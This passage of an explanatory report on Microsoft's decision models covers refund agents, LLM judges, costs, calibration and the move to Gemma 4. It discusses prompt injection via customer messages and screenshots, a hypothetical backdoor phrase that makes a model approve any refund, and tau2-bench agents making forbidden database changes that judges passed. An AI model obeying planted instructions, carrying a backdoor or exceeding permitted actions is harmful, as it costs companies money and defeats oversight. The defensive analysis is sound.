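Nopanen mentions using the model itself to detect prompt injection. That may catch crude attempts, but the detector has to process the same hostile text. A simpler defence for the refund is to leave the customer's message out when asking the model whether the company charged twice, since the answer depends on the payment records. A false claim in the message can then influence where the agent searches, but not the score that releases the money. This won't work for complaints that depend on the customer's description of what happened, such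 as a parcel that arrived broken.

The remaining objection is that people stop checking the software's decisions. Vonk, who had used Claude Code's auto mode by choice since June, points out that a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it. A reviewer who sees only the cases the software passes on will never see the mistakes it approved with high confidence. Over time, the company may also lose the staff who know how to judge a refund.

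A company can counter this by having people check a random sample of the refunds that the software approved. If the software approves 10,000 a month and people check 1% of them at $2 each, the audit costs $200 a month, or two cents per approved refund. If 3% of the approved refunds are wrong, a sample of 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.5% are wrong, the chance falls to 39%, and the company might need several months to notice. Meanwhile, it would lose $6,000 a month if each wrong refund were for $120.

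## November 2026: the model as a judge of other AI systems

A company that gives its AI refund agent new instructions needs to know whether the agent has improved. People could grade a few hundred of its cases, but Microsoft describes human grading as slow, costly and hard to scale. Many developers therefore use an LLM judge, a text-writing language model that grades the output of another AI system. To test whether a judge can replace people, developers have several people rate the same items and measure how often the judge agrees with them, as *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) describes.

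The developer first writes a rubric, a list of criteria with a weight for each. In Microsoft's documentation, the judge reads the rubric, examines the material, assigns a score and gives a reason. Microsoft Foundry makes hundreds of thousands of calls to judges like this a day, according to Microsoft's *Making evaluations cost-efficient*.

Most of the grading questions are short. Elshafey, Mahmoudzadeh and colleagues, in *Evaluate More, Spend Less*, list 11 of Foundry's evaluators, each of which checks one aspect of an agent's work. Here are four of them, applied to the agent that handled the $120 double charge:

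| Evaluator | What it asks | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task adherence | Did the agent follow instructions? | Did it refund only the extra charge? |
| Groundedness | Does the evidence support its claims? | Do the records show two charges? |
| Task completion | Did it finish the task? | Did the customer get the money? |
| Tool selection | Did it pick the right tool? | Did it search the payment records? |

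The answer to each is yes or no, or a level on a scale, which a decision model can also give.

### The comparison with 12 text-writing judges

On 18 November 2026, Microsoft began offering Microsoft-Decision-1 as a judge in Foundry Evaluations. Kim and Qardahji compared it with 12 text-writing judges, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. They ran all 13 models behind the same evaluators, on responses already labeled with the correct verdict.

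| | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Text-writing judges |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per call | 0.59 seconds | 2.14 to 8.97 seconds |
| Output per call | About 2 tokens | 170 to 440 tokens |
| Cost of 1,000 calls | $0.12 | $0.70 to $34.39 |

Kim and Qardahji timed only 60 checks of coherence and task completion, sent one at a time, and they call the ratios rough. At these speeds, 1,000 checks in a row would take about 10 minutes with Microsoft's model and between 36 minutes and two and a half hours with the others. The difference would hardly matter to a developer who grades overnight, but it matters more if a judge has to approve each reply before the customer sees it.

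The speed advantage is also much smaller than in the Copilot trial, where Microsoft reported that its model was 100 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna was among the 12 judges here, and none of them took more than about 15 times as long as Microsoft's model.

### What the price difference consists of

The cost figure makes it possible to work out the length of a typical call. According to Kim and Qardahji, the most expensive judge cost 282 times as much as Microsoft's model, so the unrounded price of 1,000 calls is $34.39 / 282, or about $0.122. At the launch price of $0.042 per million input tokens, one call contains:

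$$\frac{0.122/1{,}000}{0.042/1{,}000{,}000}\approx2{,}900\text{ tokens}$$

This fits Microsoft's description of a judge call, which contains a few thousand tokens of fixed instructions, criteria and examples but only a few hundred tokens of material to grade. Most of the cost therefore comes from processing the same fixed text again.

The other judges' written output explains only a small part of the price difference. Microsoft says output tokens cost four to six times as much as input tokens. If the multiple is five, writing 170 tokens adds 29% to the cost of a judge that reads 2,900 tokens, and writing 440 adds 76%. The rest of the difference, which runs from a factor of 5.7 to 282, must come mainly from what each company charges per input token.

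Kim and Qardahji used list prices without the discount for cached input, which is text the server has recently processed and doesn't have to process again. This makes the text-writing judges look more expensive than they often are. After Microsoft moved the fixed instructions to the start of its judge prompts, about 70% of the prompt tokens in its agent evaluations came from the cache on a typical day. The discount on those tokens is 50% to 90%, depending on the model. For the cheapest judge, that would reduce the cost of 1,000 calls from $0.70 to between $0.36 and $0.56, still roughly three to five times the price of Microsoft's model.

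Developers can also combine several evaluators in one call. Elshafey and colleagues had a judge apply five or six at once, which reduced input tokens by 61% to 71% and output tokens by 47% to 64%. For the strongest judges, quality stayed stable on several of the evaluators. A decision model can also answer several questions in one request, so combining evaluators probably narrows the gap less than caching does.

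Grading 10,000 responses with one evaluator costs $1.20 with Microsoft's model, $7 with the cheapest text-writing judge and $344 with the most expensive. These are small amounts for a small company, but $344 would add up for a team that runs the test after every change to its agent.

### Consistency

Kim and Qardahji ran 942 checks twice with four of the judges and counted how often the verdict changed:

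| Judge | Changed verdicts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 17 | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 33 | 3.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43 | 4.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 47 | 5.0% |

Kim and Qardahji did not repeat the test with the newer text-writing judges, which may be steadier. Microsoft's model doesn't pick words at random, so it is slightly surprising that it changed any verdicts. One possible cause is rounding, since a server may do the same sums in a different order when it processes other requests at the same time. The resulting differences are tiny and could change a verdict only when the probability is almost exactly at the cut-off. Kim and Qardahji advise repeating borderline checks when the result matters.

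An LLM judge can be consistent and still be wrong. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 episodes of tau2-bench, which tests agents on airline and retail customer service, and had an LLM judge grade them. The judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time, coincidentally the same rate as Microsoft's model, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring only 56.2% of the time. The benchmark scores each episode by comparing the final state of the database with the correct one.

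In 11 episodes, the agent made a database change that the rules forbade. The judge passed at least 10 of these episodes, even when it had the policy document, and a stronger judge passed six. A simple program caught all 11 by comparing only whether a change was expected with whether one had happened. For the refund agent, code should likewise check whether money left the account when it shouldn't have, whichever model grades the rest.

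### Strict and lenient settings

In Foundry, a response passes if the model gives "pass" a probability above a cut-off, which is 0.75 by default. Kim and Qardahji also tried 0.5. They compared the results with those of four text-writing judges that passed about as many good responses as Microsoft's model did at 0.5: GPT-5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, and the Luna and Sol versions of GPT-5.6. For 100 good responses and 100 bad ones, their percentages mean:

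| Judge | Bad caught | Bad let through | Good passed | Good rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft-Decision-1 at 0.75 | 78 | 22 | 70 | 30 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 at 0.5 | 69 | 31 | 79 | 21 |
| The four text-writing judges | 75 to 78 | 22 to 25 | 78 to 80 | 20 to 22 |

With the cut-off raised from 0.5 to 0.75, the model catches nine more bad responses but also rejects nine more good ones, so it still gets 148 of the 200 right. The four text-writing judges get between 153 and 158 right.

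At the default setting, Microsoft's model caught more bad responses than 10 of the 12 text-writing judges. As Kim and Qardahji point out, this count is limited evidence of good judgment, because a judge that rejected everything would catch every bad response. In their fairer comparison at 0.5, Microsoft's model passed as many good responses as the four other judges but missed six to nine more bad ones.

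Most agents in use produce far more good responses than bad ones, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 responses are good. At 0.75, the model rejects 78 bad responses and 270 good ones, so more than three quarters of the responses it rejects are good. At 0.5, it rejects 69 bad ones and 189 good ones. A text-writing judge that catches 77% of bad responses and passes 79% of good ones would do only slightly better, rejecting 77 bad ones and 189 good ones. A "pass" is more informative, since only 22 of the 652 responses that pass at 0.75 are bad.

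The raw pass rate is also misleading. This agent is right 90% of the time, but the judge passes only 65% of its responses at the default setting. If g is the true share of good responses and m is the share that the judge passes, then:

$$m=0.70g+0.22(1-g)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad g=\frac{m-0.22}{0.48}$$

With m = 0.652, this gives g = 0.9 again. By the same formula, a real improvement of 10 points appears as only 4.8 points in the judge's results. A developer can make up for this by grading more responses. Microsoft's model at 0.5 would need about a third more responses than the text-writing judge above to estimate the agent's true success rate equally well, which adds little cost at its price. But the correction works only if the developer has measured the judge's error rates on similar responses and those rates haven't changed. If a new version of the agent makes a kind of mistake that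 the judge tends to miss, grading more responses won't help.

### Verdicts near the cut-off

Kim and Qardahji caution that the model's probability is not the chance that its verdict is right. The model was right on 51% of the 241 pass-or-fail verdicts with a probability within 0.15 of the 0.75 cut-off, compared with 74% of the others.

A figure of 51% looks like a coin toss, but part of it follows from where the cut-off is. Suppose the model gives a response a 65% probability of being good. That is below 0.75, so the response fails. If the model is perfectly calibrated, 65% of such responses are in fact good, and the verdict is right only 35% of the time. A response at 0.80 passes, and that verdict is right 80% of the time. If the 241 probabilities were spread evenly between 0.60 and 0.90, the verdicts of a perfectly calibrated model would be right this often:

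$$\frac{0.325+0.825}{2}=0.575$$

The first number is the average for responses just below the cut-off, and the second is the average for those just above it. The measured 51% is only about two standard errors lower, and the probabilities may not have been spread evenly, so this is weak evidence that the model is badly calibrated. A strict judge rejects many responses that it rates as probably good, and anyone who takes its probability as confidence in the verdict will misread those cases.

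Kim and Qardahji suggest setting aside results near the cut-off for review. A person who checked all 241 of these would find that about 118, nearly half, were wrong. But about a quarter of the other verdicts were also wrong, and this review would miss them. Developers can also move the cut-off, and Saha and Husain recommend tuning it on labelled examples.

### Differences between evaluators

The averages combine several kinds of question, and Kim and Qardahji stress that results vary a lot by evaluator. A hypothetical judge that catches 92% of incoherent replies but only 64% of policy violations would catch 78% overall, given equal numbers of each. That matches Microsoft's model at its default setting, but the judge would be a poor choice for a company that mainly worries about policy.

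Evaluators also differ in what the judge must do. Fluency is largely a matter of style, while groundedness requires comparing a reply with its sources, and task completion may require following a long series of actions. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) reports that LLM judges agree strongly with people's preferences in style, but that their accuracy is less clear when correctness matters more. A decision model might have even more trouble with a long series of actions, as Jev did with multi-step derivations. A good result on coherence is therefore a poor reason to trust the same judge on task completion.

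### Grades without reasons

When a judge that writes text rejects a reply, its output might include a reason, such as that the agent promised the money within two days although the policy specifies five. The developer can check the reason against the policy and, if it is right, correct the agent's instructions. Microsoft-Decision-1 would return only a low probability of passing. The lack of a reason is a serious loss for a developer who gets 348 rejections, 270 of them false alarms.

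In the combined evaluators that Elshafey and colleagues tested, text-writing judges also explain each score and can identify the earliest turn of a conversation where something went wrong. A developer could get some of this information from a decision model by asking about each turn separately, or by replacing "Did the agent follow the policy?" with one question for each rule. Both methods work only for mistakes the developer anticipated.

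Using both kinds of judge may be more practical. Microsoft's model grades all 1,000 responses, and a text-writing judge then grades and explains the 348 that failed. With the cheapest text-writing judge, that costs about $0.36 instead of $0.70, and with the most expensive about $12 instead of $34. The second judge would also correct some of the false alarms. It would not receive the 22 bad responses that passed, so it would help to send it a random sample of the passes too.

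### A study by the seller

Microsoft sells both the model and the evaluation service, and it published the study in a post advertising the two together. The 942 checks in the consistency test, at least, were internal, so outsiders can't repeat that test. Microsoft also chose the default cut-off of 0.75. If it did so after seeing results on the same responses, the figures for that cut-off would be somewhat too favourable.

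On the other hand, Kim and Qardahji report several results unfavorable to the model, including the better accuracy of four competing judges and the 51% near the cut-off. They also point out that most text-writing judges returned almost no unreadable answers, which removes one of the usual arguments for decision models. Microsoft also sells access to the OpenAI models in the comparison, so it earns money whichever judge the customer picks. The advantages in speed and cost are large enough to remain even if the evaluation was quite biased, but the differences in accuracy are only a few points and could easily change with a different set of responses.

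A company could check the evaluators independently by having people label 200 of its own agent's responses, half good and half bad, and running them through Microsoft's model for about two and a half cents per evaluator. With 100 bad responses, the measured catch rate would be accurate to within about eight percentage points. That is enough to reveal an evaluator that doesn't work, but not to distinguish a catch rate of 69% from one of 75%. The company would have to repeat the test for version 1.1, which Microsoft also offered as a judge from 18 November.

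## November 2026: version 1.1 and the change to Google's Gemma 4

Microsoft released Microsoft-Decision-1.1 less than six weeks after the first model. Chief executive Satya Nadella presented it on 17 November 2026 at Ignite, Microsoft's annual conference, in San Francisco, according to Yeung's *Microsoft Ignite 2026 Keynote* (2026). Microsoft's own post is dated 18 November, so accounts of the release give both dates.

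The new version was generally available in Foundry immediately, and *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) lists it that way a week later. Developers can also use it through OpenRouter and Vercel, a company that hosts web applications. Technopolis News' *Decision models go mainstream, from Azure to a two-person startup* (2026) reports that decision models already received more than a quarter of the AI requests on Vercel's router in October, and that TypeSafe's models handled over 1.5 billion queries on OpenRouter in one week.

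The price did not change for customers who let Microsoft process their data in any region. Customers who want it kept within one part of the world pay 10% to 19% more, according to the price list Microsoft published with the release. Output is still free.

| Where Microsoft may process the data | Price per million input tokens | A million checks of 1,500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Any region | $0.042 | $63 |
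| United States | $0.046 | $69 |
| European Union | $0.050 | $75 |
| Asia-Pacific | $0.050 | $75 |

Version 1.1 also accepts images. A customer who can't describe an error can send a screenshot, and the model can pick the right team from it without another model converting it to text first. But a screenshot can contain a planted instruction, just as an email can. Microsoft's October safety tests covered a model that read only text, so those results may not carry over to images.

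Nadella told the audience that the model was more than ten times faster than a language model and cost one two-hundredth as much, as Nam (2026) reports in *MS, 디시전 1.1 공개…"기존 LLM보다 10배 빠르고 비용은 200분의 1"*. The cost figure matches the October trial with Xbox feedback, which used the first version. Microsoft reported much smaller gains for Copilot, which uses a decision model to choose the working environment, language model and amount of reasoning for each request. In Microsoft's own evaluation, this was 2.2 times faster and 4.4 times cheaper than using a large language model, with similar accuracy.

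Nam also reports that more than 4,000 customers used Microsoft's decision models in about the first five weeks. Epic, a medical software company, uses them for patient services, clinical care and administration. Microsoft's October model card warned against relying solely on the model for automated healthcare decisions, so it matters which of Epic's decisions a person still reviews.

### Gemma 4 and its experts

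Version 1.1 uses Gemma 4 26B A4B, which Google DeepMind released with open weights in April 2026. Google Cloud's *Gemma 4 26B A4B IT* describes a model that takes text and images, outputs text, and accepts up to 262,144 tokens. Qwen3.5-9B has the same limit, but Microsoft allowed only an eighth of it in version 1, so a base model's limit does not reliably indicate how much customers can send.

The model's name gives two sizes, 26B and A4B, because it has 25.2 billion parameters in total but uses only 3.8 billion of them for any one token, according to Microsoft's *FW-Gemma-4-26B-A4B-IT*. It is a mixture-of-experts network, which splits part of each layer into many alternative blocks, called experts, and uses a small component called the router to pick a few of them for each token. An ordinary, or "dense", network such as Qwen3.5-9B applies nearly all its parameters to every token.

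Gemma 4 26B has 128 experts to choose from, and the router picks eight, as Vultr's *Gemma 4 26B A4B IT* explains. One further expert is shared, which means that it processes every token. In the usual form of this design, the layer adds up the results:

$$y=E_{\text{shared}}(x)+g_1E_1(x)+g_2E_2(x)+\dots+g_8E_8(x)$$

Here x is the list of numbers that represents the token, E₁ to E₈ are the chosen experts, and each g is a weight that the router calculates. The model does not run the other 120 experts on that token. The router and the experts develop together during training, and despite the name, nobody assigns an expert a subject such as law or medicine.

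The number of arithmetic operations per token depends on how many parameters the model uses for that token, not on its total. At two operations per parameter used, Gemma needs 7.6 billion operations per token and Qwen3.5-9B needs 18 billion. Gemma therefore needs less than half as many operations, although it has almost three times as many parameters in total.

Despite the saving in arithmetic, the server has to store all 25.2 billion parameters, because the next token may need any of them. It also has to fetch most of them for each request. If the router chose experts at random, 100 tokens would together use practically every expert. The table shows the approximate minimum time on an Nvidia H100 that sustains 400 trillion operations a second and stores each parameter in one byte. Each figure is the time taken by the slower of two jobs, fetching the parameters or doing the arithmetic.

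| Input processed together | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 4.5 ms | 7.5 ms |
| 1,500 tokens | 68 ms | 29 ms |

On these assumptions, Gemma is slower below about 170 tokens and faster above that. A busy service can process many short requests together, so it would usually be above that threshold. DeepInfra, which rents out access to open models, puts Gemma's speed closer to that of a dense model with four billion parameters.

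The new base probably also costs Microsoft less to run. A million input tokens would occupy the chip for 19 seconds instead of 45, which at $2 an hour is about 1.1 cents instead of 2.5. Microsoft still charges 4.2 cents, which is less than the 7 cents DeepInfra charges for the same input to the unmodified Gemma.

### Where the extra speed comes from

Microsoft says version 1.1 is more than twice as fast as version 1. According to Nam, the company attributes the gains in speed and accuracy to further training and a dedicated inference engine, the software that runs a trained model.

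Training can make a model more accurate, but it does not normally change how much arithmetic a forward pass takes. The engine is a more plausible source of speed. Most inference engines have to support generating long replies token by token, but one built for a decision model can leave that out and be optimized for reading input. The new base model also needs less arithmetic, which alone would make a long request about 2.4 times faster, enough to account for the whole claimed speedup. To separate the two effects, Microsoft would have to run the old model on the new engine.

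If the claim refers to the 85-millisecond median that Microsoft reported in October, the new median is below 43 milliseconds. Customers using the model over the internet would notice little difference, because JevBench measured 459 milliseconds for version 1 through Foundry, and saving 43 milliseconds would shorten each decision by about 9%.

The time of 43 milliseconds is not directly comparable with the results that Artificial Analysis published on 8 November, because the tasks and measuring conditions differ. The fastest decision models in those results took 56 milliseconds (Celeris-1.1 Decision), 70 (Elephant 9B) and 92 (Jev 1.14) per task. Microsoft's October chart with H2O.ai's model had the same flaw of comparing times measured under different conditions.

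### Accuracy on 102 benchmarks

For version 1.1, Microsoft expanded its own comparison from 36 benchmarks to 102, with more than 385,000 questions that it says it held out from training. The model averaged 78.8% and led in seven of nine categories of ability. Nam reports that its average was the highest of the eight decision models compared.

In October, version 1 scored 83.5%. This does not mean that the new model is less accurate, because the two averages come from different questions. Suppose that the 102 benchmarks include all 36 old ones, that each benchmark counts equally, and that version 1.1 gets 85% on the old ones. Its average on the 66 new ones would then be:

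$$\frac{102\times78.8-36\times85}{66}\approx75.4$$

In this example, the new model beats the old one on every question set they share, but its published average falls by almost five points because the added benchmarks are harder. One could equally invent figures in which the new model got worse. Only results for both versions on the same questions can show how much accuracy improved.

The count of seven categories out of nine also doesn't show how large each lead is. A customer whose work falls in one of the other two may be better off with a competitor.

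### An independent index

The best evidence of improvement comes from Artificial Analysis's Decision Index. According to Microsoft's figures, which Nam reports, version 1.1 scored 68 on version 2.1 of the index, six points more than Microsoft-Decision-1 and ahead of Jev 1.14, Google's Gemini Decision 1 and the Decisions version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna.

A score of 68 does not mean that 68% of the answers were right. For most of the index, Artificial Analysis scores each question as follows:

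$$50\times\left[1+c-(p-c)^2\right]$$

Here p is the probability the model gave its chosen answer, and c is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A right answer given a probability of 90% scores 99.5, and a wrong one scores 9.5. A wrong answer given 30% still scores 45.5, because the low probability would have been a reason for the software not to act on it.

Under this rule, a model that guesses among four options and gives each guess a probability of 25% averages 53 points. The rise from 62 to 68 is therefore larger than it looks on a 0-to-100 scale. It could come from more right answers, better calibration or both. Shen and colleagues found the October model badly overconfident, so its calibration had plenty of room to improve.

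Microsoft named only competitors it had beaten. On 20 November, Baseten, which runs AI models for other companies, released bison-1, which scored 76 on the same index. Liquid AI's d1.2-ultra had 75, and Baseten's older mammoth-1 had 71, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Baseten Launches Bison-1 and Groundhog-1, Open-Weight Decision Models That Top the Leaderboard*.

Achint Srivastava, who led the project at Microsoft, explained such gaps to Technopolis News by saying that models tuned too closely to published benchmarks tend to do worse in real business use, and that version 1.1 and Jev hold up on benchmarks their makers didn't train against. This may be true of some competitors, but it is a weak defence here because private data made up 45% of version 2 of the index when Artificial Analysis introduced it.

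Bison-1's size is a simpler explanation for its lead. It is a dense model with 31 billion parameters, so it does about eight times as much arithmetic per token as Microsoft's model. Baseten's groundhog-1, released on the same day, would be a fairer comparison because it is a mixture of experts with 26 billion parameters, of which about four billion are active.

The index may also overstate or understate the difference for a particular customer. Two of its six parts, which together make up 30% of the score, cover factual knowledge and very hard exam questions, which hardly matter for sorting support tickets.

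### What happened to version 1

Microsoft did not withdraw the first version when it released the second. Kim and Qardahji presented it as a new judge on the same day, and Microsoft does not appear to have announced a retirement date for the first version.

Existing customers can therefore run both versions on the same requests and set new cut-offs before they switch. They also need to check each language they use, because upgrading could reduce accuracy in less common ones. According to Microsoft, Google trained Gemma 4 on more than 140 languages and it supports over 35 without further work, whereas Alibaba lists 201 for Qwen3.5.

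### American products on Chinese models

Since the move to Gemma, Microsoft's decision model no longer depends on a Chinese base model. Other American companies have also built on Qwen, including Cloudflare, which used it for Clef.

Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen, which he called very good, fast and cheap. Open weights also let a company adapt the model to its own task, as Microsoft did.

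The security argument against a Chinese base model is stronger for some risks than for others. Using open weights, for example, does not require sending data to China. Microsoft ran its version of Qwen in its own cloud, so a customer's ticket did not have to pass through Alibaba's servers.

Hidden behaviour is harder to rule out. A developer could in principle train a model to respond to a secret phrase, and a decision model with such a flaw might approve any refund request that contained it. Further training on ordinary examples might not remove the flaw, because the phrase might never occur in them. Testers can search open weights more thoroughly than a closed model, but they can't try every phrase. The same doubt applies to any base model whose training outsiders can't inspect, including Gemma, so the argument depends on how much one trusts the supplier and the government it answers to.

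Companies may also come to depend on free releases that later stop. VentureBeat reported that Alibaba and some other Chinese companies had begun to withhold their newest models from fully open release. Google instead loosened its terms with Gemma 4, replacing its custom licence with Apache 2.0, the licence Qwen3.5-9B uses. This weakens the case, at least for decision models, that American companies need a Chinese base model. Baseten's bison-1, which led the index on 20 November, is also a version of Gemma 4.

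Microsoft's switch suggests that replacing a base model need not take long. The second release came 39 days after the first, though work on the switch may have started before the first release. Microsoft had the training data and a narrow interface that hid the base model from customers. A company that has built many different products directly on Qwen would need much longer.

No published evidence shows that politics caused the switch. Microsoft had announced at launch that it would soon move to another base, but it does not appear to have explained why it left Qwen, or why it chose Google's model after naming OpenAI's and its own as candidates. Neither image input nor the mixture-of-experts design required leaving Qwen, since Qwen3.5-9B can interpret images and Alibaba uses mixture-of-experts designs in some Qwen models.
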